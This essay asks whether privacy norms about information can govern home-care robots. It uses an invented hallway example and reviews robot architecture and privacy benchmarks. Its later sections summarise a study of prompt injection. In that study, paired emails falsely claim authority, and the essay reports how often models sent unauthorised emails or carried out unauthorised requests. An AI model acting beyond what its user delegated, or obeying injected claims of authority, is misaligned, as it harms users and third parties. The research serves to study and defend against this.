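# Norms for Physical Action by AI Agents: Whether Rules About Information Are Enough for Robots

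## Contextual integrity and robots that act

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum presents in *Privacy in Context*. It is a way to judge whether information about people flows appropriately for the social setting. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor loses no privacy unless the doctor repeats the description to someone inappropriate, such as an employer. Researchers have recently applied the theory to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to decide what an agent may disclose and to whom.

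An embodied agent is an AI system that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a physical device, which can be anything from a humanoid robot to a motorised lock. Like other agents, it passes on information, but it can also move things, open doors and touch people. It is an open question whether rules about information are enough to govern such an agent, and a simple household example illustrates the problem.

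### The hallway

In this invented example, an elderly resident lives alone in a ground-floor flat and walks with a frame. The resident owns the frame and leaves it in the hallway, against the wall beside the bedroom door, before lying down. The resident's daughter, who lives in another town, bought a home-care robot for the flat and gives it instructions by phone. A nurse visits twice a week. The robot has a wheeled base, two arms with grippers and several cameras, and can operate the front-door lock and the heating.

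One afternoon, while the resident is resting in the bedroom, the daughter tells the robot to clear the hallway, where there is a delivery box, a pair of shoes and the frame. She does not mention the frame, and the resident has not heard the instruction. A storage cupboard at the far end of the flat has room for all of it.

### Contextual integrity

The theory starts from the fact that people mostly deal with one another in some capacity, such as nurse and patient or teacher and pupil. A context, in Nissenbaum's sense, is a structured social setting such as health care, education or the marketplace. It has roles, norms that guide how people in those roles behave, and purposes, without which the roles and norms make little sense. A visitor from outer space who recorded everything hospital staff do, but never learned that hospitals exist to relieve illness, could not explain what they saw.

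Some of a context's norms govern information, while others govern matters such as who may touch a patient in a hospital. An informational norm has five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it may pass from sender to recipient. The first three are specified by the role in which each person acts, and one person can be two of them, as a patient is when she reports her own symptoms. Nissenbaum rejects the division of information into public and private as too coarse, because the same fact can be proper in one place and improper in another. For example, it is inappropriate for a personnel officer to ask a candidate for a bank manager's job about marital status, but the question is fine on a date.

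The fifth parameter, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the flow may take place. Under confidentiality, the recipient may not share the information further. Under consent, the information may flow only after the subject agrees. Under compulsion, nobody asks for consent, as when a witness testifies under oath. Reciprocity requires each person to confide in the other, which friends expect but a doctor does not owe a patient. On this view, theories that equate privacy with control over one's own information mistake one transmission principle for the whole of privacy.

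Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, divide the analysis into four steps. The analyst first identifies the flow, including all five parameters, since a missing one leaves the result inconclusive. The analyst then identifies the entrenched norms, which people in the context already follow, and compares the flow with them. If the flow departs from the norms, the analyst asks whether the departure is legitimate anyway.

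The comparison can detect a loss of privacy even when people are already in public view, as drivers are when they pay a motorway toll by electronic tag. A collector who took cash did not know who the drivers were and soon forgot the cars. The tag sends an identity number to a database that keeps a permanent record and that many other people can consult. Nissenbaum points out that the information type, the recipients and the transmission principle have all changed, although the driver is no more visible than before.

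She admits that a test that measures new practices against old ones tends to be conservative. She replies that a breach is a warning that obliges people to examine the change, which they may end up embracing. Analysts examine it at three levels. They ask first who gains and who loses from the new flow, then how it affects wider values such as fairness, freedom and democracy, and finally how it serves or damages the ends of the particular context. The last level explains why voting rules can differ so sharply between related settings. Citizens vote in secret to protect their equal voice, while members of a parliament vote openly because they answer to the people they represent.

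To apply the theory to the flat, suppose the resident falls in the bathroom on a Monday evening, gets up unaided and tells nobody. The robot's cameras record the fall, and the robot reports it to the nurse who arrives on Tuesday.

| Parameter | Value in this flow |
|---|---|
| Subject | The resident, as patient |
| Sender | The robot, as home helper |
| Recipient | The nurse, as the clinician looking after the resident |
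| Information type | A health event: the time and place of the fall, and the fact that the resident got up unaided |
| Transmission principle | Confidentiality: the nurse may use the report for the resident's care and may not share it beyond the people providing that care |

A plausible entrenched norm of home care is that a helper who sees a patient fall tells the nurse, who keeps it confidential. If the robot counts as a helper, its report to the nurse conforms to this norm. But human helpers go home in the evening, so before the robot came, the nurse learned of a fall on a Monday night only if the resident chose to mention it. Compared with that practice, the robot's report is a departure that needs examining, because the sender is new and the transmission principle no longer includes the resident's discretion.

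The nurse gains an accurate history. The resident may gain treatment for whatever caused the fall, but loses the option of keeping quiet, which could matter a great deal to someone who dreads a move to a care home. The wider value of independence in one's own home also weighs against automatic reporting. Reporting can serve the ends of health care, since a nurse cannot treat a problem that nobody reports, but it can also hinder them. Nissenbaum observes that people with a stigmatised condition may avoid doctors if they cannot count on confidentiality, and a resident who learns that every stumble goes on file might start shutting the robot out of the bathroom. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot tell the nurse in confidence, provided the resident knows that it does this. Someone who gives more weight to independence would require the resident's consent each time.

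If one parameter changes, the flow has to be judged again. If the recipient is the daughter, the flow belongs to family life as well as health care, and many parents decide what to tell their children about their own health. If the recipient is the robot's manufacturer, no entrenched norm of the sickroom supports the flow.

Research on language models has applied contextual integrity loosely. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine studies that use the theory, some about chatbots and others about agents that write emails or fill in forms. One typical design gives the agent access only to the data its task requires. They object that most of the nine reduce the theory to stopping leaks of sensitive data or complying with a statute, without examining the norms of the context.

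### How an embodied agent works

The robot in the flat repeats a loop of sensing, choosing a step, moving and checking the result. In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the group Grid Robotics divides this work among three layers, which differ in what they decide and usually in speed.

The robot first collects pictures of the hallway from its cameras and the positions of its arms from sensors in the joints. Some robots also sense depth or touch. These data go to the planner, the model that interprets an instruction and chooses the robot's steps. Today the planner is often a general model trained on text and images. Ordinary software around it stores memories, lists the available skills and records what each call returned. Given "clear the hallway" and a picture, the planner has to work out what "clear" means, which objects are in the way and where to put each one. If the instruction or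 the picture is too unclear, it can ask the daughter or look again from another angle.

Once the planner has chosen a step such as "grip the frame", it usually sends the step to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *CLIFT* (2026) gives an example using a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The model receives images from two cameras in the robot's head and data on its posture, including the positions of its upper-body joints. It then outputs target angles for the arms and hands, a walking velocity and a heading for the next 1.6 seconds. After that, it takes new readings and produces the next batch. A separate controller converts the targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright.

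The commands end at the actuators, which are parts such as motors, grippers, valves and locks that turn commands into physical effects. A command has no physical effect in the hallway until it reaches one of these parts.

A planner can also work without the vision-language-action model. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a language model itself picks the gripper's next position, and simple software with no learned component works out the joint movements. Planners can also write a short program that runs several movements in a row before the model looks again.

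According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, body control runs at roughly 50 to 1,000 cycles a second and some commercial motor skills at about 5 to 200, while a large general model acting as planner can take from several seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision. If the resident steps into the hallway during that time, the planner is too slow to react. The group's design therefore includes an event monitor, a small model or a set of fixed rules that tracks the scene continuously and can stop the motion without waiting for the planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a related function in a commercial planner from Google, which hands motor execution to a vision-language-action model, halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear.

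Checking the result can be hard, since a gripper can close exactly as commanded and still miss the cup. Grid Robotics separates four questions: whether the robot's software accepted the request, whether the motion has ended, whether the intended physical effect holds, and whether that effect is what the user wanted. In the hallway, the first three answers could all be yes with the frame in the storage cupboard, but the fourth would still depend on what the daughter meant. Planners also have trouble judging their progress. When Hansen and Xu's team asked the Google model to sort video frames into five bands of task progress, it was right 57.4% of the time.

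Many embodied agents are much simpler than this. A motorised lock has one actuator to drive the bolt and perhaps a sensor to detect whether the bolt is out. A heating controller reads a thermometer and opens or closes a valve. Neither needs a vision-language-action model, because neither has to work out how to move. A planner can send them commands the same way it calls a grasping skill, so the machine that carries the box out of the hallway can also unlock the front door for the nurse or turn the heating down overnight.

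### Deployment in late 2026

Most robots at work today have little in common with the one in the flat. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) counts around 5 million industrial robots in use, and most deployed robots are single-purpose machines that repeat a task such as spray-painting cars. Humanoids are far fewer, but their number is rising fast. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 in 2024 and are projected to ship around 82,000 in 2026. Homes have become a market too. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino reported for Reuters in October 2026 that a San Francisco company is betting on humanoids for a house-cleaning service.

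Factory trials show what current vision-language-action models can do under fairly orderly conditions. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, and *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model and next-generation gene prediction* (Dotson, 2026) reports a 96% success rate in packing car parts at Mercedes-Benz. The system picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in the order the production line needed, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). One model tracked the workflow and a second moved the arms and hands. DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the percentage is based on.

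General-purpose models have begun to control robot arms without robot-specific training. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts, a higher average than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 0.88% through the same interface. By October, a second team had raised Astra's score on the benchmark to 81.9% by letting it study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, 2026).

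Mistakes are harder to recover from on physical robots, since extra steps cannot repair a dropped vase. In the second team's trials on eight real machines, without demonstrations, Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts with plugs. On a humanoid, deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and a single manipulation trial lasted over an hour. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40% overall success rate for the same model on real hardware, with some unsafe grasps among the failures. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, puts robots in daily life five to ten years away. A robot that a family could leave alone with the resident is therefore probably still some years off, although each of its parts exists in some form.

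### Norms, specification and audit

A norm is a standard of conduct that people in a group expect of one another. Breaking a norm gives others grounds for complaint, whereas breaking a habit at most surprises them. Laws and norms overlap but are not the same. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Norms also differ from instructions. The instruction "Clear the hallway" expresses what the daughter wants done, while a norm would bear on what the robot may do as it clears the hallway. Such a norm is an action norm, a rule about what an agent may, must or must not physically do to a person, thing or place, and on what condition.

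A norm is specified when it is written out so fully that two people who apply it to the same events reach the same verdict. Most households expect people not to leave the kitchen in a dangerous state, but that expectation is unspecified. The team that tested Astra on eight robots sketched what a specified version might look like for a robot making breakfast. The refrigerator must be closed within one minute of being opened, a burner with nothing on it must be off within two minutes, and the robot must never touch a person. "Cooked" means a core temperature of at least 70°C. The numbers are only illustrations, but anyone with a clock and a thermometer could apply them. The rule about the fall report becomes specified in the same way when its five parameters are given definite values, though people could still dispute whether a stumble counts as a "health event".

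In an audit, someone other than the system checks whether its recorded conduct met a stated norm. This requires a written norm and a record detailed enough to compare with it. For the fall report, a log of what the robot told the nurse and when may be enough. Physical conduct can require a more detailed record. In one simulated run from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the robot opened a refrigerator to store milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. The door was shut by the end, so an inspector who saw only the final state of the kitchen would have found nothing wrong. For the hallway, the record would have to show where the frame and the resident were from minute to minute.

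## What norms about information leave out

Suppose the robot takes the daughter literally and carries the walking frame to the storage cupboard along with the box and the shoes. The resident wakes, reaches for the frame beside the bedroom door and finds it gone. Something has gone wrong, but no information has reached the wrong person, because the daughter already knew about the frame and the robot told nobody else.

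The case suggests an argument that informational norms are not enough for robots. It has three premises:

1. Informational norms judge flows of information.
2. Two acts can involve the same flows although one is acceptable and the other is wrong.
3. Norms that cannot tell two such acts apart are insufficient for an agent that performs them.

If the premises hold, a robot needs another kind of norm too. This gap argument follows from Nissenbaum's definitions rather than from an established objection to her theory. The main criticisms collected in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology* (Prégent, 2025) are all about how well the theory handles information. Some critics think social norms are too weak a basis for moral judgement, or doubt that people will agree on which norms should prevail. Others worry that the theory can justify harmful technology that follows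 established norms, or that it cannot preserve individual rights such as autonomy.

### What informational norms can judge

None of the five parameters of an informational norm covers where the frame ends up or whether the resident can stand without it. Later restatements of the theory do not add such a parameter. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) merges the subject, sender and recipient into one parameter, and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) includes the purposes for which people use the information.

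The theory has trouble even with some data. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, raises the problem of bare GPS coordinates, which appear to have no meaning and therefore escape the theory's norms. A walking frame in a cupboard is even further from the theory's subject matter. It is a metal object, and the resident is stranded whether or not anyone records or reports its position.

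### Matched pairs

Two acts involve the same flows when every parameter of every flow has the same value in both acts. The wording of the messages can differ, and two reports of a fall are the same type of information even if the falls happened on different days.

Suppose the robot carries out the daughter's instruction on two afternoons, moving only one object each time. On Monday it takes the delivery box to the cupboard and leaves the frame where it is, and on Tuesday it does the reverse. Both times, its cameras film the whole hallway and it sends the daughter a list of where each object now stands. Both reports have the same subject (the resident), sender (the robot), recipient (the daughter), information type (the location of household objects) and transmission principle (the person who gave the instruction receives a report on the result). Monday's work is harmless, but Tuesday's leaves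 the resident unable to reach the bathroom safely.

A walking frame may reveal a health condition, but it is on the list on both days, so treating it as health information changes both flows equally. If the robot instead sends no report and deletes its images as soon as it has finished, it passes on nothing about the resident on either day, yet Tuesday's act is still wrong.

The robot's failure to inform the resident does not fully explain what went wrong either. Telling the resident afterwards that the frame is in the cupboard would do little good, since the resident still could not walk there to get it. Asking beforehand would help, but only because the resident could then tell the robot to leave the frame alone. The resident would be refusing to let the robot take an object, not to let it disclose information.

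In a second example, the robot needs a ladder to change the bulb in the resident's hallway. The resident's ladder is in the flat, and a neighbour's identical ladder leans against the wall of the shared passage outside. Whichever ladder the robot takes, it returns it undamaged ten minutes later and reports only that the light works. Using the resident's ladder is fine, but taking the neighbour's without asking is a minor wrong, even if the neighbour never finds out. Taking it would not be wrong in a building where people borrow each other's ladders freely. The custom about borrowing differs between the two buildings, but the flows of information are the same.

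The two examples show different kinds of wrong. The hallway case is wrong because of the effect on the resident's ability to walk, since the resident may well own both the box and the frame. The ladder case is wrong because of whose ladder it is, since nobody is worse off in any lasting way. Adding one more test to the informational norms, such as a test for risk of injury, would therefore cover the hallway case but not the ladder case.

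To behave well in these cases, the robot has to recognise a walking frame and know who owns which ladder. But needing a fact to act properly is different from passing that fact to the wrong person. A driver has to see that a traffic light is red, but a driver who ignores the light has not violated anyone's privacy.

The remaining premise is a matter of logic. Let F(a) be the parameter values of all the flows in an act a, and suppose a scheme's verdict V depends only on F. If F(a) = F(b), then V(a) = V(b), so the scheme must permit both acts in a pair or forbid both. Permitting both lets the robot strand the resident, and forbidding both stops it from putting away a delivery box.

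This limitation matters less for a chatbot, because a chatbot affects other people mostly by telling somebody something. A software agent can also do harm without disclosing anything, for example by deleting a folder of family photographs. A robot meets the problem far more often, since nearly every useful thing it does in the flat moves or touches something. The argument also leaves open what should fill the gap. Perhaps existing injury and property law already covers most of it.

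### Acts that need two verdicts

Some of the robot's acts raise only a question about information, some only a question about physical conduct, and some raise both.

| Act | Information that flows | Physical effect | Norms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming the resident asleep | Images, to whoever can view them | None | Informational |
| Moving the frame to the cupboard | None is necessary | The resident cannot reach the frame | Action |
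| Opening a bedside drawer | The contents, to the cameras and anyone with access to them | The robot handles the resident's belongings | Both |
| Touching the resident's wrist to take a pulse | Heart rate, to the nurse | The robot holds the resident's arm | Both |

In the mixed cases, the physical action and the information gathering can each occur without the other. A robot with its cameras off could still rummage through the drawer by touch, and the resident could reasonably object. If a visitor photographed the open drawer and sent the robot the picture, the robot would see the same contents without touching anything. A wristwatch can measure the resident's pulse without the robot gripping the resident's wrist, and the robot can hold the resident's arm steady without measuring anything.

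The physical contact and the sharing of information therefore need to be judged separately, and the robot's act is acceptable only if both are. Judging them together is risky because permission for one can seem to cover the other. The nurse may be entitled to know the resident's heart rate, but this does not mean the robot may take hold of the resident's arm during sleep to measure it. A resident might also accept the touch but prefer that the reading stay in the flat.

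The row an act belongs in can depend on who is watching. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that an agent's actions can give information away even when it transmits nothing sensitive. For example, an agent that people often ask to read messages aloud can infer something about their eyesight. Similarly, a visitor who sees the robot bring the frame to the bedside learns that the resident needs one. If nobody learns anything new from it, moving the frame raises only a question of physical conduct.

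### The scope of Nissenbaum's theory

Nissenbaum has a good answer to the gap argument, which is that the theory in her 2015 article is a theory of informational privacy. She describes informational norms there as a subclass of the general norms that govern a social context, and she includes "action-governing norms" in her list of what a context contains. She leaves rules about physical conduct, such as who may touch a patient, to others.

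This answer succeeds as a defence of the theory. A developer would still be stretching the theory too far by concluding, from appropriate information flows alone, that a robot behaves properly. Few people would defend that conclusion outright, but designers could reach it without noticing if contextual integrity were their only account of social norms.

Nissenbaum's account of contexts also offers advice on writing the missing norms. She argues that specialists in a field, such as health care or education, are better placed than privacy experts to identify its roles and norms. For the hallway, that might be an occupational therapist, who would know that a walking frame has to stay within reach of the bed. She also observes that explicit rules cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. Courts, stock exchanges and hospitals have many such rules, while parties, shopping malls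 and beauty parlours have few. Rules about physical conduct are probably just as uneven. A private home has few written rules, so a robot's designers would have to work out most of the norms from what residents and carers already do.

### Walzer and the movement of goods

Contextual integrity draws on an earlier theory that also covered physical things. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built on *Spheres of Justice*, in which the political philosopher Michael Walzer asks how a society should distribute its goods. He argues that different goods belong to different spheres, each with its own principles, and that using success in one sphere to gain command over another is a form of tyranny. Nissenbaum applied this to information and argued that surveillance in public places can be unjust, even tyrannical, because it breaks the norms of the contexts it intrudes on.

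People had long asked whether a good such as money or medical care should go to a particular person. Nissenbaum asked the same question about facts, and her early vocabulary shows the debt. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that her 2004 article has two kinds of informational norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal in a context, so a patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. Norms of distribution govern how information moves from one party to another.

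Walzer's treatment of goods is clearest in the case of money. In *Money and commodities*, an excerpt from the book, he asks first what money can buy and only then how people come to have it. Every society has what he calls blocked exchanges, things that money may not buy. *Spheres of Justice #6*, a summary by the blogger merjet46 (2019), lists human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, marriage rights and exemption from jury duty, among others. Arneson (2016), discussing the book in *On complex equality*, notes that either law or social custom can block an exchange.

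Walzer's idea of blocked exchanges is one way to think about material transfer, which is the passing of a physical thing, or of control over it, from one person or place to another. On his approach, a transfer can be wrong because of what the thing means in its sphere, even if the buyer and seller both agree to it. In a shop, payment normally settles who controls a thing, but it would be natural to say that the daughter's payment for the robot cannot buy control over the resident's means of walking. That is a reason to reject "I bought the robot" as a justification for removing the frame.

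However, the approach covers only part of what a robot does. *Spheres of Justice* is about who gets which goods across a whole society. The frame in the cupboard still belongs to the resident, and nobody has traded anything for it. Walzer's question does not arise at all when a robot grips a wrist too hard or leaves a burner on.

His reliance on shared meanings is also open to dispute. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that political arguments almost never begin from a shared understanding of how to distribute a good. People who agree that everyone should receive some medical care still disagree about elective surgery and heart transplants. A family can disagree similarly about a walking frame. The resident sees it as a support that has to stay close, while the daughter might see it as a tripping hazard for visitors. Appealing to the frame's meaning will not settle the matter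 until someone decides whose understanding counts. Here the resident has the stronger claim, because the resident depends on the frame.

### Physical privacy in robotics

Privacy may cover more than information. *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (Rueben, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) reviews the literature and divides privacy into informational, physical, psychological and social branches. The physical branch contains personal space, territoriality (including intrusion and contamination) and modesty. Modesty can lead a patient to ask for a doctor of the same sex. To study it with robots, the researchers suggest asking people whether they would feel comfortable changing a shirt while alone in a room with a robot staring at them.

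On this broader view, some of the wrongs that informational norms miss are still privacy violations. The philosopher Adam Moore, whose definition Rueben and colleagues include, describes privacy as control over access to oneself and to information about oneself. By that definition, an unwanted grip on the wrist and an unwanted report of the pulse would violate the same right. The resident's objection to a robot feeling around in a bedside drawer is also about privacy, because the drawer is part of the resident's territory.

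The box and the frame raise the same physical privacy concerns, though. In both cases the robot enters the same hallway and handles the resident's belongings at the same distance from the bedroom door, so if one is a territorial intrusion, the other is too. The relevant difference is that the resident needs the frame to walk, and personal space, territory and modesty do not cover that need.

Rueben and colleagues were also looking for concepts that researchers could measure in experiments with people, rather than writing norms. A concept such as personal space does not specify when a robot may enter that space. A robot has to come very close to help the resident out of bed but not to deliver the post, so a norm would have to state when closeness is acceptable.

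### EAPrivacy

Informational norms remain important for robots, and there is evidence that AI models have had difficulty following them in physical settings. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) built EAPrivacy, a benchmark with more than 400 scenarios in over 60 scenes, such as homes, offices and laboratories. They tested 16 models that could serve as a robot's planner, but did not use a robot. The models read structured descriptions of where objects were and, in most scenarios, short notes on what a robot would see and hear, then replied with lists, ratings, choices or plans.

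The benchmark has four tiers of increasing difficulty.

| Tier | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the one private object, such as a passport, among 3 to 30 ordinary objects | The worst model found it 26% of the time and the best 96% |
| 2 | Choose the most appropriate of three actions as the situation changes | The best model scored 59%, and several scored 18% |
| 3 | Carry out a task without disturbing something that a person wants to keep private | Between 71% and 98% of plans violated privacy |
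| 4 | Choose between protecting privacy and a more urgent norm, such as responding to a cry for help | Models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time |

Tier 3 closely resembles the hallway. In one scenario, the model learns that someone has hidden a surprise gift and is then instructed to move everything from that spot. The models tended to follow the instruction literally. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, always picked an acceptable action when given three to choose from, but it violated privacy in 78% of cases when it wrote its own plan. It could evidently recognise an acceptable action but usually failed to apply that judgement while planning.

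Models that did well on written privacy problems also did not reliably protect privacy in physical tasks. Shen and colleagues report that Gemini and GPT-5 models leaked no secrets on an earlier benchmark of text scenarios. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that keeps secrets in conversation will also respect them while tidying a desk.

The exact percentages deserve less weight. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra may do much better. Five raters with PhD-level education supplied the human judgements, and the scenarios follow US norms. The wording of the questions may also have caused some of the failures. In Tier 1, 14 of the 16 models often took "sensitive" to mean dangerous or fragile, and listed items such as knives and glass cups. The 18% scores in Tier 2 are below the 33% expected from random guessing, partly because the models tended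 to choose neutral actions over the best ones.

EAPrivacy also mixes the two kinds of norm that the gap argument separates. In Tier 3, a plan counts as a privacy violation if it reveals the private item or merely interacts with it. A robot that moved the wrapped gift to another shelf would fail even if nobody learned anything. Tier 2 treats cleaning a room during a private meeting as inappropriate, which could be because the robot would overhear the conversation or because it would get in the way. The scores do not distinguish between these reasons. If developers improved a planner's score by teaching it to protect secrets, it might leave the gift alone but still take away the walking frame, because the frame is not secret.

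### Revising, supplementing or replacing the theory

Privacy researchers disagree about whether contextual integrity is adequate for AI agents, even for information alone. Jenkins and colleagues report on a workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where 30 experts discussed the security and privacy of agents. They describe disagreement over whether the theory should be revised, supplemented or replaced. Some would discard it because agents operate in settings that do not yet have well-defined norms for judging a flow of information. Others hold that its basic intuition is sound and that only its practical application has to change. Agents challenge the theory because they can work in several contexts at once, turn one instruction into actions across many services and influence the norms by which people judge them.

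Similar doubts came up in June 2026 at the annual symposium on contextual integrity. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026) write in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* that participants repeatedly questioned whether consent mechanisms, privacy regulation and contextual integrity itself are sufficient for today's information systems. In the opening discussion, with Nissenbaum on the panel, participants said that agents make it harder to tell who is sending information, who is receiving it and whose interests the agent serves. They also valued the theory for its attention to community norms and suggested new ways to map the information flows that agents create.

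Prégent argues that the theory cannot assess a technology that severely disrupts the norms of its context, because the analyst no longer has a valid practice to compare it with. For example, Nissenbaum used library confidentiality rules to judge the logging of web searches. Prégent objects that those rules draw their authority from the purposes of libraries and cannot simply be applied to the web. She accepts comparison with existing practice when a new technology enters an existing context, such as an AI assistant that joins a medical practice. A home-care robot that does a human helper's job seems to be such a case. The comparison is less reliable if the robot also controls the front door and acts for a daughter in another town, since no human helper in the flat ever combined those roles.

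Even if everyone agreed on every informational norm in the flat, those norms could not distinguish moving the box from moving the frame, because both involve the same information flows. Of the three options, the gap argument most naturally supports supplementing the theory, with informational norms for what the robot records and reports and action norms for what it moves and touches. Revising the theory would be enough only if its five parameters could describe moving the frame to the cupboard.

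## Whether an action can be treated as a flow of information

Contextual integrity's five parameters could describe moving the frame if the move counted as a flow of information. This is the strongest case against separate action norms, because almost everything the robot does begins with a message. The daughter's instruction reaches the planner, the planner sends commands to the gripper, and the result reaches the resident. If that chain is one flow, from the person who asks to the person affected, contextual integrity can judge it and the gap argument fails.

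In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) develop this idea for software agents. They study prompt injection, in which text an agent encounters during a task, such as an email, leads it to do something its user never authorised. They use contextual integrity to decide whether an agent should act at all, as well as what it may disclose.

### Requests as flows

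They model an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever or whatever it affects. Each parameter of an informational norm then has a counterpart in the action.

| Parameter | Meaning for an agent's action | In the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anyone whose data or interests the action affects | The resident |
| Sender | Whoever made the request | The daughter |
| Recipient | Whoever receives the output, or the system that the action changes | The hallway and the cupboard, and through them the resident |
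| Information type | The action or data transfer requested, including side effects | Moving the box, the shoes and the frame |
| Transmission principle | The authority for the action: what the user has delegated, and within what limits | The daughter's authority to instruct the robot |

After filling in the parameters, the agent still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests and protects third parties.

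Under this analysis, the robot would have to do much more than take the daughter literally. It would have to check that the caller is the daughter, ask whether her authority extends to the resident's belongings, and consider the resident's interests even though the resident gave no instruction. A robot that did all this might well leave the frame alone.

*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a related extension, from privacy to the safety of language models. It represents a context as a set of subjects, senders, recipients, information types and transmission principles. Each flow (s, s_d, r, i) has a subject s, a sender s_d, a recipient r and an information type i. A set of flows F complies with the norms if, for every flow in F, at least one transmission principle p gives p(s, s_d, r, i) = true.

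Under this formula, an action complies if it satisfies any one of the principles. If the principles include "the robot's owner gave the instruction", taking the frame on the owner's instruction complies, however badly the resident needs it. A designer could write a stricter principle, but p depends only on the four values in brackets, so one of those values would have to include the resident's need.

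Hu and colleagues trained a small model to classify cases as permitted, prohibited or out of scope under three laws: the EU's data protection regulation, its AI Act and the US health privacy law. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.3%. The cases involve data breaches and misuse of AI systems, so the result isn't evidence that the formula works for physical handling.

### The paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether agents respect the limits of what a user has delegated. They built 4,200 pairs of workplace emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by one clause. One email includes a claim that the assistant already has authority to act, for example under a company policy, while the other has a neutral clause, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine.

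An assistant that could send email then handled each message under two kinds of instruction. Restrictive instructions, such as a request to summarise pending legal emails, authorised only reading, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Permissive instructions also authorised replies. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows the share of cases in which each model sent an email.

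| Instruction and email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive instruction, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Restrictive instruction, email claiming authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Permissive instruction, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Permissive instruction, email claiming authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

Llama sent an unauthorised email about half the time, mostly because it failed to treat a request for a summary as a limit on what it could do. The false claim of authority added only about four percentage points. The user's instruction raised Llama's send rate by 44 to 48 points, but SecAlign's by only 12 to 15. Training against attacks had apparently made SecAlign worse at recognising the limits of its authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have targeted the typical wording of attacks rather than who had authorised what.

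The standard of zero emails under the restrictive instruction is a little harsh, because the assistant's standing instructions also let it consider common communication norms, and a human secretary might acknowledge a contract without asking. Both models are also old now.

More recent models did better in a different test but still made mistakes. The researchers wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let the assistant handle certain requests from a colleague, who later asked for something the user had not authorized. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 carried out 30% to 36% of these unauthorized requests when they had no history with the colleague, and 7% to 24.5% after they had seen between one and ten legitimate requests.

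Another of their tests, closer to the hallway case, used 100 scenarios in which a single email thread contained one request that the assistant had authority to carry out and another that it did not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated explicitly that outside emails needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. "Clear the hallway" also combines several requests, and a robot could easily treat permission to move the box as permission to move the frame. Treating actions as flows therefore helps to identify a weakness in planners.

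### Claims that an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every deceptive request without also blocking some legitimate ones. An agent often has to rely on claims it cannot verify, and a deceiver can claim whatever would make the action appropriate if it were true. If the agent rejects every claim it cannot verify, it will reject true ones too. Even an agent that correctly identifies the sender and the authority may believe a false story about whose interests are at stake.

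They support this with a conditional proof. Suppose an action is appropriate in situation w⁺ and inappropriate in situation w⁻, but the agent observes the same thing in both. Let p be the probability that it acts on that observation. It wrongly acts in w⁻ with probability p and wrongly refuses in w⁺ with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. The proof does not show that every deployment contains such a pair, and better verification can let the agent tell the two situations apart.

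Suppose the daughter adds on the phone that the resident has agreed to have the frame put away. An email assistant might be unable to check this claim, but the robot can knock on the bedroom door and ask. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose digital credentials that let others verify whom an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Such a credential could also help by confirming what the daughter has delegated to the robot, but it could not confirm that the resident agreed to anything this afternoon.

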